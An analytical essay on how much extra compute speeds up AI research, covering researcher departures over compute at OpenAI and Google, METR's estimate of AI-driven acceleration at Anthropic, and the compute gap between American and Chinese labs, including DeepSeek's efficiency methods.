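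Five sources said the team's trouble getting compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned, but another said the team had been short of compute from the start. Sutskever was reportedly the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute. If the team's share fell because he lost that influence, the cut is evidence about internal politics, not about the value of the team's research.

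### Jerry Tworek and OpenAI's main research programme

Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research who led work on reasoning models, left OpenAI in January 2026 after seven years. The Financial Times reported that the company had repeatedly refused his requests for more resources. He wanted to work on continual learning, in which a model learns new information over time without forgetting what it already knows. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thought the company's existing approach to large language models was more promising.

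Ten current and former employees told the newspaper that OpenAI increasingly refused requests from people working on other kinds of research, or granted them too little compute to show whether an idea worked. Such small grants can be almost useless, because small tests cannot confirm a promising idea.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that foundational research remained central and still used most of the company's compute. Both his account and the employees' can be true, because OpenAI could use most of its total compute for research while giving none to a researcher whose additional request fell outside the main programme.

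### Noam Shazeer and Google

Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, left Google to start a company, and in 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion for his return. He became a co-leader of Gemini, Google's main family of models. The Wall Street Journal reported that he later told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project (Clark, Woo and colleagues, 2026, *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley*). He left for OpenAI shortly afterwards.

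The order of events suggests that compute played a part, but not how large a part. *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* (Moyo, 2026) quotes Shazeer's public statement, in which he called the decision difficult, praised his colleagues and did not mention compute. People rarely criticise an employer in such statements, so the omission is weak evidence either way. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which could make joining it very profitable.

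Hoodline's *Bay Area Brain Drain As Google AI Stars Bolt Over Chip Squeeze* (2026) cites a Los Angeles Times report from May that researchers were leaving Google because it directed TPUs towards high-priority projects and paying cloud customers. Several former employees said they had founded start-ups to secure the compute they needed.

### Compute per researcher as a recruiting offer

Labs also use compute to attract staff. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised in July 2025 that the company's new superintelligence lab would have by far the most compute per researcher. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) lists access to compute among the things top researchers consider, along with pay and a company's chances of leading the field.

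A new lab can offer each researcher a competitive amount of compute with far fewer GPUs, because it has few researchers and few or no customers. Suppose a start-up has 20,000 H100s, uses 90 percent of them for research and employs 40 researchers. Each researcher would have 450 GPUs on average, not far below the middle estimate of 580 for OpenAI, although the start-up has only about 1 percent of OpenAI's compute. But the start-up's largest possible experiment would use 18,000 GPUs, while OpenAI could put several hundred thousand on one project.

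Such an offer is expensive. The hourly price of an H100 on a one-year rental rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis cited in *硅谷AI现状*, an article from the Chinese technology news site 量子位. At the later price, 20,000 H100s would cost about $410 million a year. Some cloud companies also want multi-year contracts with up to 30 percent paid in advance. Investors have started to help, and the start-up programme Y Combinator set up a GPU cluster for its companies in July.

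Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in 2025, but three members of its founding team returned to OpenAI in January 2026 despite the lab's high share of compute for research. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) suggests that trouble getting enough GPUs may have been a factor, though a former OpenAI researcher in contact with the start-up's staff said the departures had more to do with money.

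### What a refused request shows

When a lab refuses a request for compute, its managers consider another use of the GPUs more valuable. Even if the lab doesn't charge researchers for compute, running one experiment means giving up another. Economists call the value of one more unit of a limited resource its shadow price. A positive shadow price means that one more GPU would be worth something to the lab, but it isn't enough to estimate how much a large increase would add.

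If Ai2 had 2.5 times as many GPUs and could run every job in its queue, the gain in research output could fall anywhere in a wide range, depending on the elasticity of output with respect to compute.

| Elasticity | Increase in output from 2.5 times the compute |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 58% |
| 1.0 | 150% |

The queue could be equally long in all four cases, because researchers will submit any job that might help them if they give up nothing by doing so. The organisers of Canada's competition for GPU time report that some researchers also ask for more than they need.

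A single refusal to give a project compute may show very little about how many dollars managers think the project is worth. A project that needs 1,000 H100s for 30 days would cost about $1.7 million at the March 2026 rental price. If the lab could rent more GPUs at that price, a refusal would mean only that managers expected the project to be worth less than $1.7 million. If no GPUs were available to rent, managers might refuse a project they thought was worth far more, because they had a better use for the GPUs.

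Disputes also tend to be about how a lab divides its compute rather than how much it has. Google reportedly moved compute from Shazeer's team to another project, which left the company's total unchanged. A researcher's frustration at being refused compute does not measure how much the lab would gain by buying more. If managers choose well, the projects they refuse are the least valuable ones proposed, and running them would add little. If managers choose badly, the lab could discover more by dividing its existing GPUs differently.

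The people who describe shortages often have reasons to emphasise them. A researcher who leaves may prefer to blame a lack of GPUs rather than mention a better salary, and a founder raising money to buy GPUs needs investors to believe they are scarce. Reporters also hear more from people whose requests failed than from those who got what they wanted. Kahn's sources, however, risked losing money by speaking, because OpenAI's exit agreements let the company take back former employees' shares if they criticised it.

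Executives also have an interest in describing compute as scarce. In June 2026, a few months after OpenAI had raised $122 billion, much of it for computing infrastructure, OpenAI's Greg Brockman suggested that the lab with the most compute would win if rivals' models kept improving at about the same pace. Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win* quotes him as saying that the world would not have enough compute to meet demand, but he was talking mainly about customers' use of AI agents. A lab can have too few GPUs to serve all its customers even when its researchers have as many as they can use well, although it may then take GPUs from research to serve customers.

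### Internal data that would measure the return

Labs could measure the return to compute much better than outsiders can. For every request, they would need to record the amounts requested and granted, how promising managers thought the project was before they decided, and how the project turned out, even if it failed.

A lab can measure the output of research on training methods by counting the GPU-hours saved when a change lets models reach the same loss with less compute. Suppose a project uses 500,000 GPU-hours and finds a change that saves 3 percent on training runs totalling 50 million. It saves 1.5 million GPU-hours, three times what it used. But if the lab ran ten such projects and only two succeeded, it would have used 5 million GPU-hours to save 3 million, while a record of only the successes would show 1 million used to save 3 million.

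Managers' ratings would let a lab fairly compare projects that just made the quarterly cut with those that just missed it, as long as the lab tracked whether the refused projects found compute elsewhere. A data centre opening late could also allow a fair comparison if engineers delayed projects according to which machines they needed, because the delays would have little to do with the quality of the research.

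A system like Ai2's would also make an experiment easy to run, because a manager could raise the shares of randomly chosen projects. But under the sample-size assumptions used earlier for compute grants, detecting an elasticity of 0.1 by doubling compute takes about 6,600 projects. A lab with 300 new projects a quarter would need more than five years. Giving half of the projects ten times the compute would shorten this to two quarters, but a lab would have enough compute to do that only for small projects.

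A lab could learn whether compute or people are scarcer by letting team leaders trade one for the other. At $2.35 per GPU-hour, a researcher who is paid for at $2 million a year costs as much as about 97 H100s running all year. If most leaders gave up GPUs to hire someone, people would be the scarcer input at that price, and if most did the reverse, compute would be.

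## How much of faster research inside labs comes from added compute

In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI tools. A reply on the forum LessWrong argued that much of it came from compute instead. Comparing a lab with itself over time avoids many of the differences between companies and universities, such as pay and secrecy. But Anthropic got better AI tools and more compute at the same time, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

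### METR's estimate

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks of access to the company. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR reviewed data on model performance, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

The main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the 95 percent range as 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

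METR tentatively judges that AI tools cause about 80 percent of the current increase in the pace of research, though it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check the figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, notes that the redactions include the reasons for crediting AI (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

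METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It also expects no significant shortage of experiment compute over the next year, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Both statements are compatible with a large recent increase in experiment compute, and a lab can avoid a shortage by buying more.

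The interviews suggest that Anthropic's researchers had good uses for more compute. One said that code no longer limited them, only ideas and compute. Others described trying many more experiments at once, which takes more GPUs unless the experiments get smaller.

### How the credit splits

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

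progress = A × labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Here, progress means the rate at which a lab improves its methods, compute means research compute, and labour includes the help that staff get from AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold increase in labour would require AI tools as useful as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings.

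If AI tools multiply labour by K, each GPU becomes more valuable because researchers have more ideas to test on it. In this model, the value of one more GPU depends on the ratio of labour to compute, so a lab that can buy GPUs at a constant price should keep buying until its research compute has also grown K-fold. Progress then rises by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55 percent of the gain and compute for 45 percent.

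If we apply the split to METR's 80 percent, AI tools account for 44 percent of the acceleration and compute for 36 percent. The factors below are for a doubling of the pace.

| Cause | Share of the acceleration | Effect on the pace |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools | 44% | 1.36 times |
| Added research compute | 36% | 1.28 times |
| Everything else | 20% | 1.15 times |
| All three | 100% | 2.00 times |

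Without the added compute, Anthropic's pace would have risen to 1.56 times its earlier level instead of doubling. Tadepalli concludes that regulations restricting research compute would slow AI development more than METR's figure suggests.

METR's 80 percent and Tadepalli's 44 percent could both be right, because they may measure different things. If Anthropic bought the extra GPUs only because AI tools had made them more useful, then without the tools it would have lost the gains from both the tools and the extra GPUs, which together make up 80 percent of the acceleration. Tadepalli's 44 percent is the effect of the tools with compute held at its earlier trend.

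### If added compute gets more expensive

The 44 percent figure assumes that Anthropic could buy as much compute as it wanted at a constant price. But a lab that needs more GPUs quickly may have to outbid other buyers or use GPUs that serve paying customers. The first ones it takes may be idle overnight, but taking more would reduce its revenue.

Suppose the cost of one more GPU is multiplied by m each time research compute doubles. A lab that weighs this cost against the value of faster progress will then increase its compute by K^e instead of K, where

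e = 0.55 ÷ (0.55 + log₂ m)

The next table keeps METR's 80 percent as the joint share of AI tools and added compute, and a twofold acceleration overall.

| Rise in the cost of one more GPU for each doubling of research compute | Research compute relative to its earlier trend | Credit to AI tools | Credit to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.74 times | 44% | 36% |
| 15% | 1.59 times | 50% | 30% |
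| 50% | 1.42 times | 57% | 23% |
| 100% | 1.32 times | 62% | 18% |
| 300% | 1.20 times | 68% | 12% |
| No more GPUs available | 1.00 times | 80% | 0% |

Tadepalli's main claim, that AI tools account for less than half of the gain in research speed, therefore fails if the cost rises by more than about 15 percent per doubling. A rise of that size is quite plausible. The rental price of an H100 rose 38 percent between October 2025 and March 2026, although demand from the whole industry drove that increase. Compute still accounts for a substantial share of the gain unless the cost rises very steeply.

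The result depends less on the exact form of the model. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a formula in which labour is a poorer substitute for compute than in the simpler model above. In its example, unlimited labour with fixed compute could speed up progress only about 30-fold, while in the simpler model the speed-up has no limit. The two give similar results for small changes. With fixed compute and equal weights on the two inputs, ten times the labour speeds up progress 2.8-fold in Forethought's example and 3.2-fold in the simpler model. Using Forethought's formula in the table would shift only about two percentage points of credit from AI tools to compute, even in the row for a 300 percent rise.

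### How much faster the staff became

The estimate of how much AI tools sped up the staff also depends on how much compute was added. Cotra assumes compute grew no faster than before. A model's capability depends on its training compute and on "compute multipliers", methods that achieve the same result with less compute. If training compute stays on trend, the multipliers must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for capability to improve twice as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.

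If labour and experiment compute matter equally, making research 2 to 3 times faster with fixed compute requires labour to rise by the square of the speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If experiment compute grew as much as labour, a rise of 2 to 3 times in both would be enough at first.

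Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times. If research compute had also grown 12 times above its trend, the formula would predict progress 12 times as fast, far more than METR found. Even with no extra compute, it would predict progress 3.9 times as fast. The staff's figure therefore fits Cotra's assumption better than Tadepalli's, but people may overestimate how much AI helps them, and part of the gain could have been offset by ideas becoming harder to find.

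An experiment gives a more reliable measure, though only for a narrow task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster using one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. METR assigned the models at random, which separates the effect of the model from the participants' skill. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The experiment did not measure the gain over working without AI, and speeding up a script is closer to engineering than to finding new ideas.

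### What labs spend

In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026), Josh You of Epoch AI reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year, and its planned total for 2026 is triple what it spent in 2025.

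Added compute can explain an acceleration in research only if research compute grew faster than before, because it was already growing fast in the earlier period. If Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was $6.8 billion, as reported, its spending grew about 4.0-fold a year from 2023 to 2025 and 4.8-fold a year after that. By the third quarter of 2026, spending was about 1.25 times what the earlier trend would have given, if the figures cover the same costs. Higher rental prices may account for some or all of that difference.

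The constant-price case needs research compute at 1.74 times its trend. Anthropic spent about 60 percent of its 2025 cloud bill on training models. If total compute was 1.25 times its trend, research would have needed about 84 percent of it to reach 1.74 times. That shift would have been difficult while the customer business was growing so quickly, with revenue rising about tenfold a year according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* These figures suggest that added compute accounts for less than 36 percent of the speedup, although Anthropic could have moved GPUs from final training runs to experiments, which would not show in the totals.

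Todd also observes that higher revenue pays for more compute. If better AI tools led to better models, and those models brought in the revenue, then faster research caused part of the growth in compute as well as resulting from it.

Comparing what labs spend on staff and on research compute gives a rough check on the exponents. In this model, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, a lab that divides its budget well spends about 1.2 times as much on staff as on research compute. Tadepalli cites Epoch AI estimates in which staff cost less than research compute, which implies a lower exponent for labour. If staff cost half as much as research compute, the exponents would be one-third for labour and two-thirds for compute. At a constant price for compute, the 80 percent would then split into 27 percent for AI tools and 53 percent for compute.

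The check is weak for Anthropic because Epoch AI could not separate the company's staff costs from its other spending. It has separate figures only for the much smaller MiniMax and Z.ai. AI agents also run on GPUs, so part of the compute bill is spending on labour. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion on staff and $2 billion on research compute, including $500 million to run agents. If the agents are counted as labour, the lab spends $1.5 billion on labour and $1.5 billion on compute.

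### Google DeepMind's experience

Google DeepMind gave compute more of the credit. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported the lab's October statement that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The lab's internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

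If new ideas were getting harder to find, the AI tools may have kept progress from slowing down, so a steady index does not rule out an effect. The explanation for Argon supports the view that compute matters, but it groups compute with organisational investment and includes no figure for either.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, emphasised AI more in an interview published on 29 November. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. That help could still have had little effect on the overall pace, and neither account includes an estimate of how much progress would have slowed without the tools or without the added compute.

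### Records that would separate the causes

The most useful record would be Anthropic's monthly GPU-hours since March 2024, divided among experiments, final training runs, AI agents working for staff, and customers. It would show directly whether experiment compute rose above its trend. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how they allocate compute, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures, but the company would have to publish earlier months too to show a change in trend. According to Bot Mutiny, during METR's visit Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety research.

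Dates would also help identify the cause, because staff usually get a new model on a particular day, while new data centres open on a schedule set long before. The model would be the likelier cause if the rate of discoveries, measured by the training compute they save, rose soon after it arrived and experiment compute had not changed. Added compute would be the likelier cause if the rate rose after a data centre opened while staff were still using the same model.

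To replace the assumed price in the table, the lab would also need to record what it gave up for its additional research GPUs. This could be rent, lost customer revenue or a delay to a final training run.

METR could extend its fixed-task experiment by choosing a task that requires training a model and randomly assigning GPU budgets as well as AI models. Under Greenblatt's exponents, an AI model that makes people 1.8 times as productive would raise progress by 38 percent, doubling compute would raise it by 37 percent, and doing both would raise it by 89 percent. If the better AI model helped much more when participants also had more GPUs, this simple formula would understate how much researchers with AI tools depend on compute.

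## American and Chinese labs with unequal compute

American and Chinese AI companies differ in fewer ways than industry and university groups do, which makes them easier to compare. Both employ strong full-time researchers and engineers and train general-purpose models to sell or give away, but their compute differs greatly. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, projects that at the end of 2026 the five largest American developers will average about ten times the compute of their five largest Chinese counterparts. Yet the best Chinese models appear to be only months behind, which seems to suggest that losing most of its compute would set a lab back only slightly.

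IFP considers access to advanced chips America's main advantage. China produces more doctoral graduates in science and engineering, has several times the electricity generating capacity, and can train models on the same public internet data. However, Stanford HAI reports that the United States has more AI talent than any other country, although the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen by 89 percent since 2017. Kyle Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives that China's AI industry concentrates more on efficiency, adoption and physical uses of AI than its American counterpart, partly because it is short of compute and capital.

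### The compute gap

Chinese companies disclose little about their compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They worked out how much heat the cooling units on four buildings could remove, which implied that the computers inside could draw 286 megawatts. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips the three working buildings held.

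Horinger's estimated capacity was about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is roughly 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

The national gap is smaller than the gap between these two sites. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, a ratio of about seven to one. Chip production is more unequal. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. However, Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips.

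A country's total compute is a poor guide to how much any one lab has. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that compute matters at the level of a single project. It estimated that OpenAI had 5 to 10 percent of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1 percent, so a country with less compute could catch up by concentrating it in one project.

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centres. ByteDance later gained access to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through a Malaysia-based company, according to Semafor's *ByteDance sidesteps US restrictions to buy Nvidia chips* (2026). Estimates of Chinese companies' compute based on where chips are located would miss this capacity.

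None of these figures measures compute per researcher. If a Chinese lab had a tenth of an American lab's compute and a third of its researchers, each of its researchers would have about 30 percent as much compute as one at the American lab.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Stanford's AI Index put the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, a figure Caixin Global (2026) also reported. Such a percentage is hard to interpret. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, GPT-5.5 scored only about 5 percent higher than GPT-5, but OpenAI took more than eight months to make that gain.

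Epoch AI measures how many months Chinese models lag behind American ones. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model and finds how long ago the best American model last had the same score or a lower one. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months. The shortest lag was four months, and the longest was the 14 months it took a Chinese model to pass GPT-4.

Raschka (2026) used a similar method on a different index in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* He counted the days between the release of an open-weight model's parameters and the first public release of a proprietary model that scored at least as high. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026. By 3 December no open-weight model had scored higher than Kimi, and the lag had grown to 93 days.

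Other studies also compare open-weight with closed models, a reasonable substitute for comparing Chinese with American ones because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks, eight of them private, so developers could not see the questions. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used the length of tasks that models can complete, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looked at computer security.

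| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Capabilities index, early 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Barry | Computer security | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that developers of open models tune them to public tests, so the shortest estimates of the lag are probably too low. Results for Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous model, also varied widely with the test. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published in July 2026 (scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). A week later, British and American government institutes assessed K3's ability to carry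 out cyberattacks. It scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

The lag can also look short just after the leaders make a big advance, because it is counted from when they passed the follower's score. In early 2026 the best open-weight models were on average 8 points behind on Epoch AI's index. The leaders have been gaining 14 points a year, so at that pace an open-weight developer would need almost seven months, not four, to reach the leaders' current score.

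The lag is also uncertain because, as Raschka notes, labs may have reached a given score earlier with private models. If an American lab holds a model back for four months and a Chinese lab holds its own back for one, the true lag is three months longer than the gap between their release dates.

### How DeepSeek saved compute

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, combined three ways of saving compute or memory. The first is a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only about 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each token. In most layers, a small network picks eight of 256 blocks of parameters, called experts, for each token, and one further block processes every token.

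DeepSeek trained V3, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, training took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all the parameters for every token would have taken 18 times as much compute, though it would probably have produced a better model.

V3 also compresses the memory that attention needs when a model writes text. For every earlier token, a standard model stores two vectors, a key and a value, in each of its attention heads. With V3's 128 heads and 128 numbers per vector, that would be 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. DeepSeek instead stores one short vector c and reconstructs the keys and values from it:

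c = W₁h, k = W₂c, v = W₃c

Here h is the token's internal vector, and training sets the matrices W₁, W₂ and W₃. The vector c has 512 numbers, and the model stores another 64 for the token's position, so the total falls 57-fold. For a text of 128,000 tokens, V3 needs about 9 gigabytes instead of 512. Many other models already share keys and values among heads, so this comparison overstates DeepSeek's advantage over them. Compared with a model that has eight shared sets of keys and values, the saving is about 3.6-fold.

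The third saving came from doing most of the multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which take twice the memory and run at half the peak speed. Because 8-bit numbers are poor at representing both very large and very small values, DeepSeek rescaled the numbers in small blocks, added up partial results at higher precision, and kept the most sensitive parts of the model in 16 or 32 bits. In its tests, the loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss with 16-bit training.

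DeepSeek-R1, released a month later, added reasoning to V3 through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from the ones that score well. The usual method trains a second large model to predict how good an answer will be. DeepSeek instead had the model write a group of answers to each question and compared each score with the group's average:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

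If four of 16 answers are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more likely. Comparing the answers with each other avoids the computation the second model would require, and the compressed attention memory reduces the computing resources needed to generate so many long answers.

### What the published cost leaves out

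DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips that Nvidia made for China. At $2 an hour, that is $5.6 million. DeepSeek stated that the figure covers only the official training run, not earlier research and trial runs. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of collecting data. The run used 2,048 GPUs, which would have cost about $61 million to buy at $30,000 each.

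If final runs made up between 9.6 percent of DeepSeek's research compute spending, as at OpenAI, and 22.6 percent, as at MiniMax, its research compute for V3 cost between $25 million and $58 million. DeepSeek later put the cost of the additional training for R1 at $294,000, but this too excludes the cost of V3, the model R1 started from.

Even so, V3 took little compute to train for a model of its quality, as did other Chinese models. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and its capabilities index.

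| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.3 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 139.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145.1 |

Alibaba came within about 2 points of Grok 4, a gap equal to two months of progress at the leading labs' pace, with roughly a hundredth of the training compute. But OpenAI's GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with about an eighth of its compute, so the comparison may mainly show that xAI used its chips inefficiently. Epoch AI calls its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, which means they could be wrong by a factor of 30.

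The closest match in compute is between Qwen3 and gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI designed to run cheaply. Qwen3 scored almost 6 points higher. Alibaba evidently uses its training compute efficiently, although OpenAI had little reason to put its best methods into a model it was giving away.

### What a lag of months implies

A lag of a few months sounds small, but leading labs' compute grows so fast that even a large shortfall should cost only a year or two. Suppose the leaders have R times the follower's compute, their compute grows g-fold a year, and better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability a-fold a year. If the follower uses the leaders' latest methods, its lag in years is

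lag = log R ÷ log(g × a)

If the lab with less compute uses methods as old as the models it is matching, better methods do not help it catch up, and its lag is log R ÷ log g.

The next table uses g = 3.3, the yearly growth in the world's AI computing capacity according to Stanford HAI, and an assumed value of a = 3.

| Lag | Compute gap if the follower's methods are equally old | Compute gap if it has the latest methods |
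|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4 months | 1.5 times | 2.1 times |
| 7 months | 2.0 times | 3.8 times |
| 9 months | 2.4 times | 5.6 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 9.9 times |

A tenfold compute gap should therefore produce a lag of about 12 months with the latest methods and 23 months with old ones. Most measured lags are shorter than both. This suggests that Chinese labs do better than their compute alone would predict, but by much less than the contrast between "a tenth of the compute" and "a few months" implies.

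Part of the difference may come from how labs use their compute. If a lab had a tenth of OpenAI's research compute but spent the same share of it on final runs as MiniMax, it would have about a quarter of OpenAI's compute for those runs. With the latest methods, a fourfold gap implies a lag of about seven months, close to Epoch AI's average. The lab would run fewer experiments as a result, but this matters less if it can learn from other labs' experiments.

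### The advantage of following

Followers can learn from published papers which approaches work and skip many of the failures. Google, for example, had used the mixture of experts in large language models several years before DeepSeek did. Knowledge also flows the other way, since DeepSeek and Moonshot publish many of their own methods, including Moonshot's changes to the Muon optimiser.

A lab that is behind can also train its model on answers from a rival's model, a practice called distillation. A million answers of 8,000 tokens each would cost $120,000 at an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, far less than it costs to develop a frontier model. American labs hide their models' full reasoning partly to prevent this.

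Such learning makes the lag a poor measure of research productivity, as an invented example shows. A leader finds 20 improvements a year, and a follower with a tenth of the compute finds two. Each learns of the other's improvements after six months. The leader stays nine improvements ahead, and the two together find 22 a year, so the follower stays about five months behind. If the follower did no research, it would be six months behind. If the two did not learn from each other, the follower's own research would give it six improvements after three years, compared with the leader's 60, and it would be 2.7 years behind.

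The follower in this example finds a tenth as much as the leader, which implies an elasticity of 1. Its five-month lag mostly reflects how fast improvements spread, so the lag is weak evidence that compute hardly matters. A follower can also get only so far, because it cannot copy methods that nobody has found yet. Interconnects describes open models as in perpetual catch-up because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

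Learning from others is still hard, and having more compute does not guarantee that a lab will do it well. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the leaders on 3 December 2026, almost twice as far behind as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon designs its own AI chips and almost certainly has much more compute than Moonshot, though it may have used little of it on Ergo.

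A change in access to rivals' models could help separate the effect of following rivals from that of compute. Ahmed (2026) warned in November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as export controls and a crackdown on distillation took effect. If the lag grew soon after American labs blocked distillation, while Chinese labs' compute kept growing as before, losing access to rivals' answers would be the more likely cause. If chip supplies tightened at the same time, either change could explain the longer lag.
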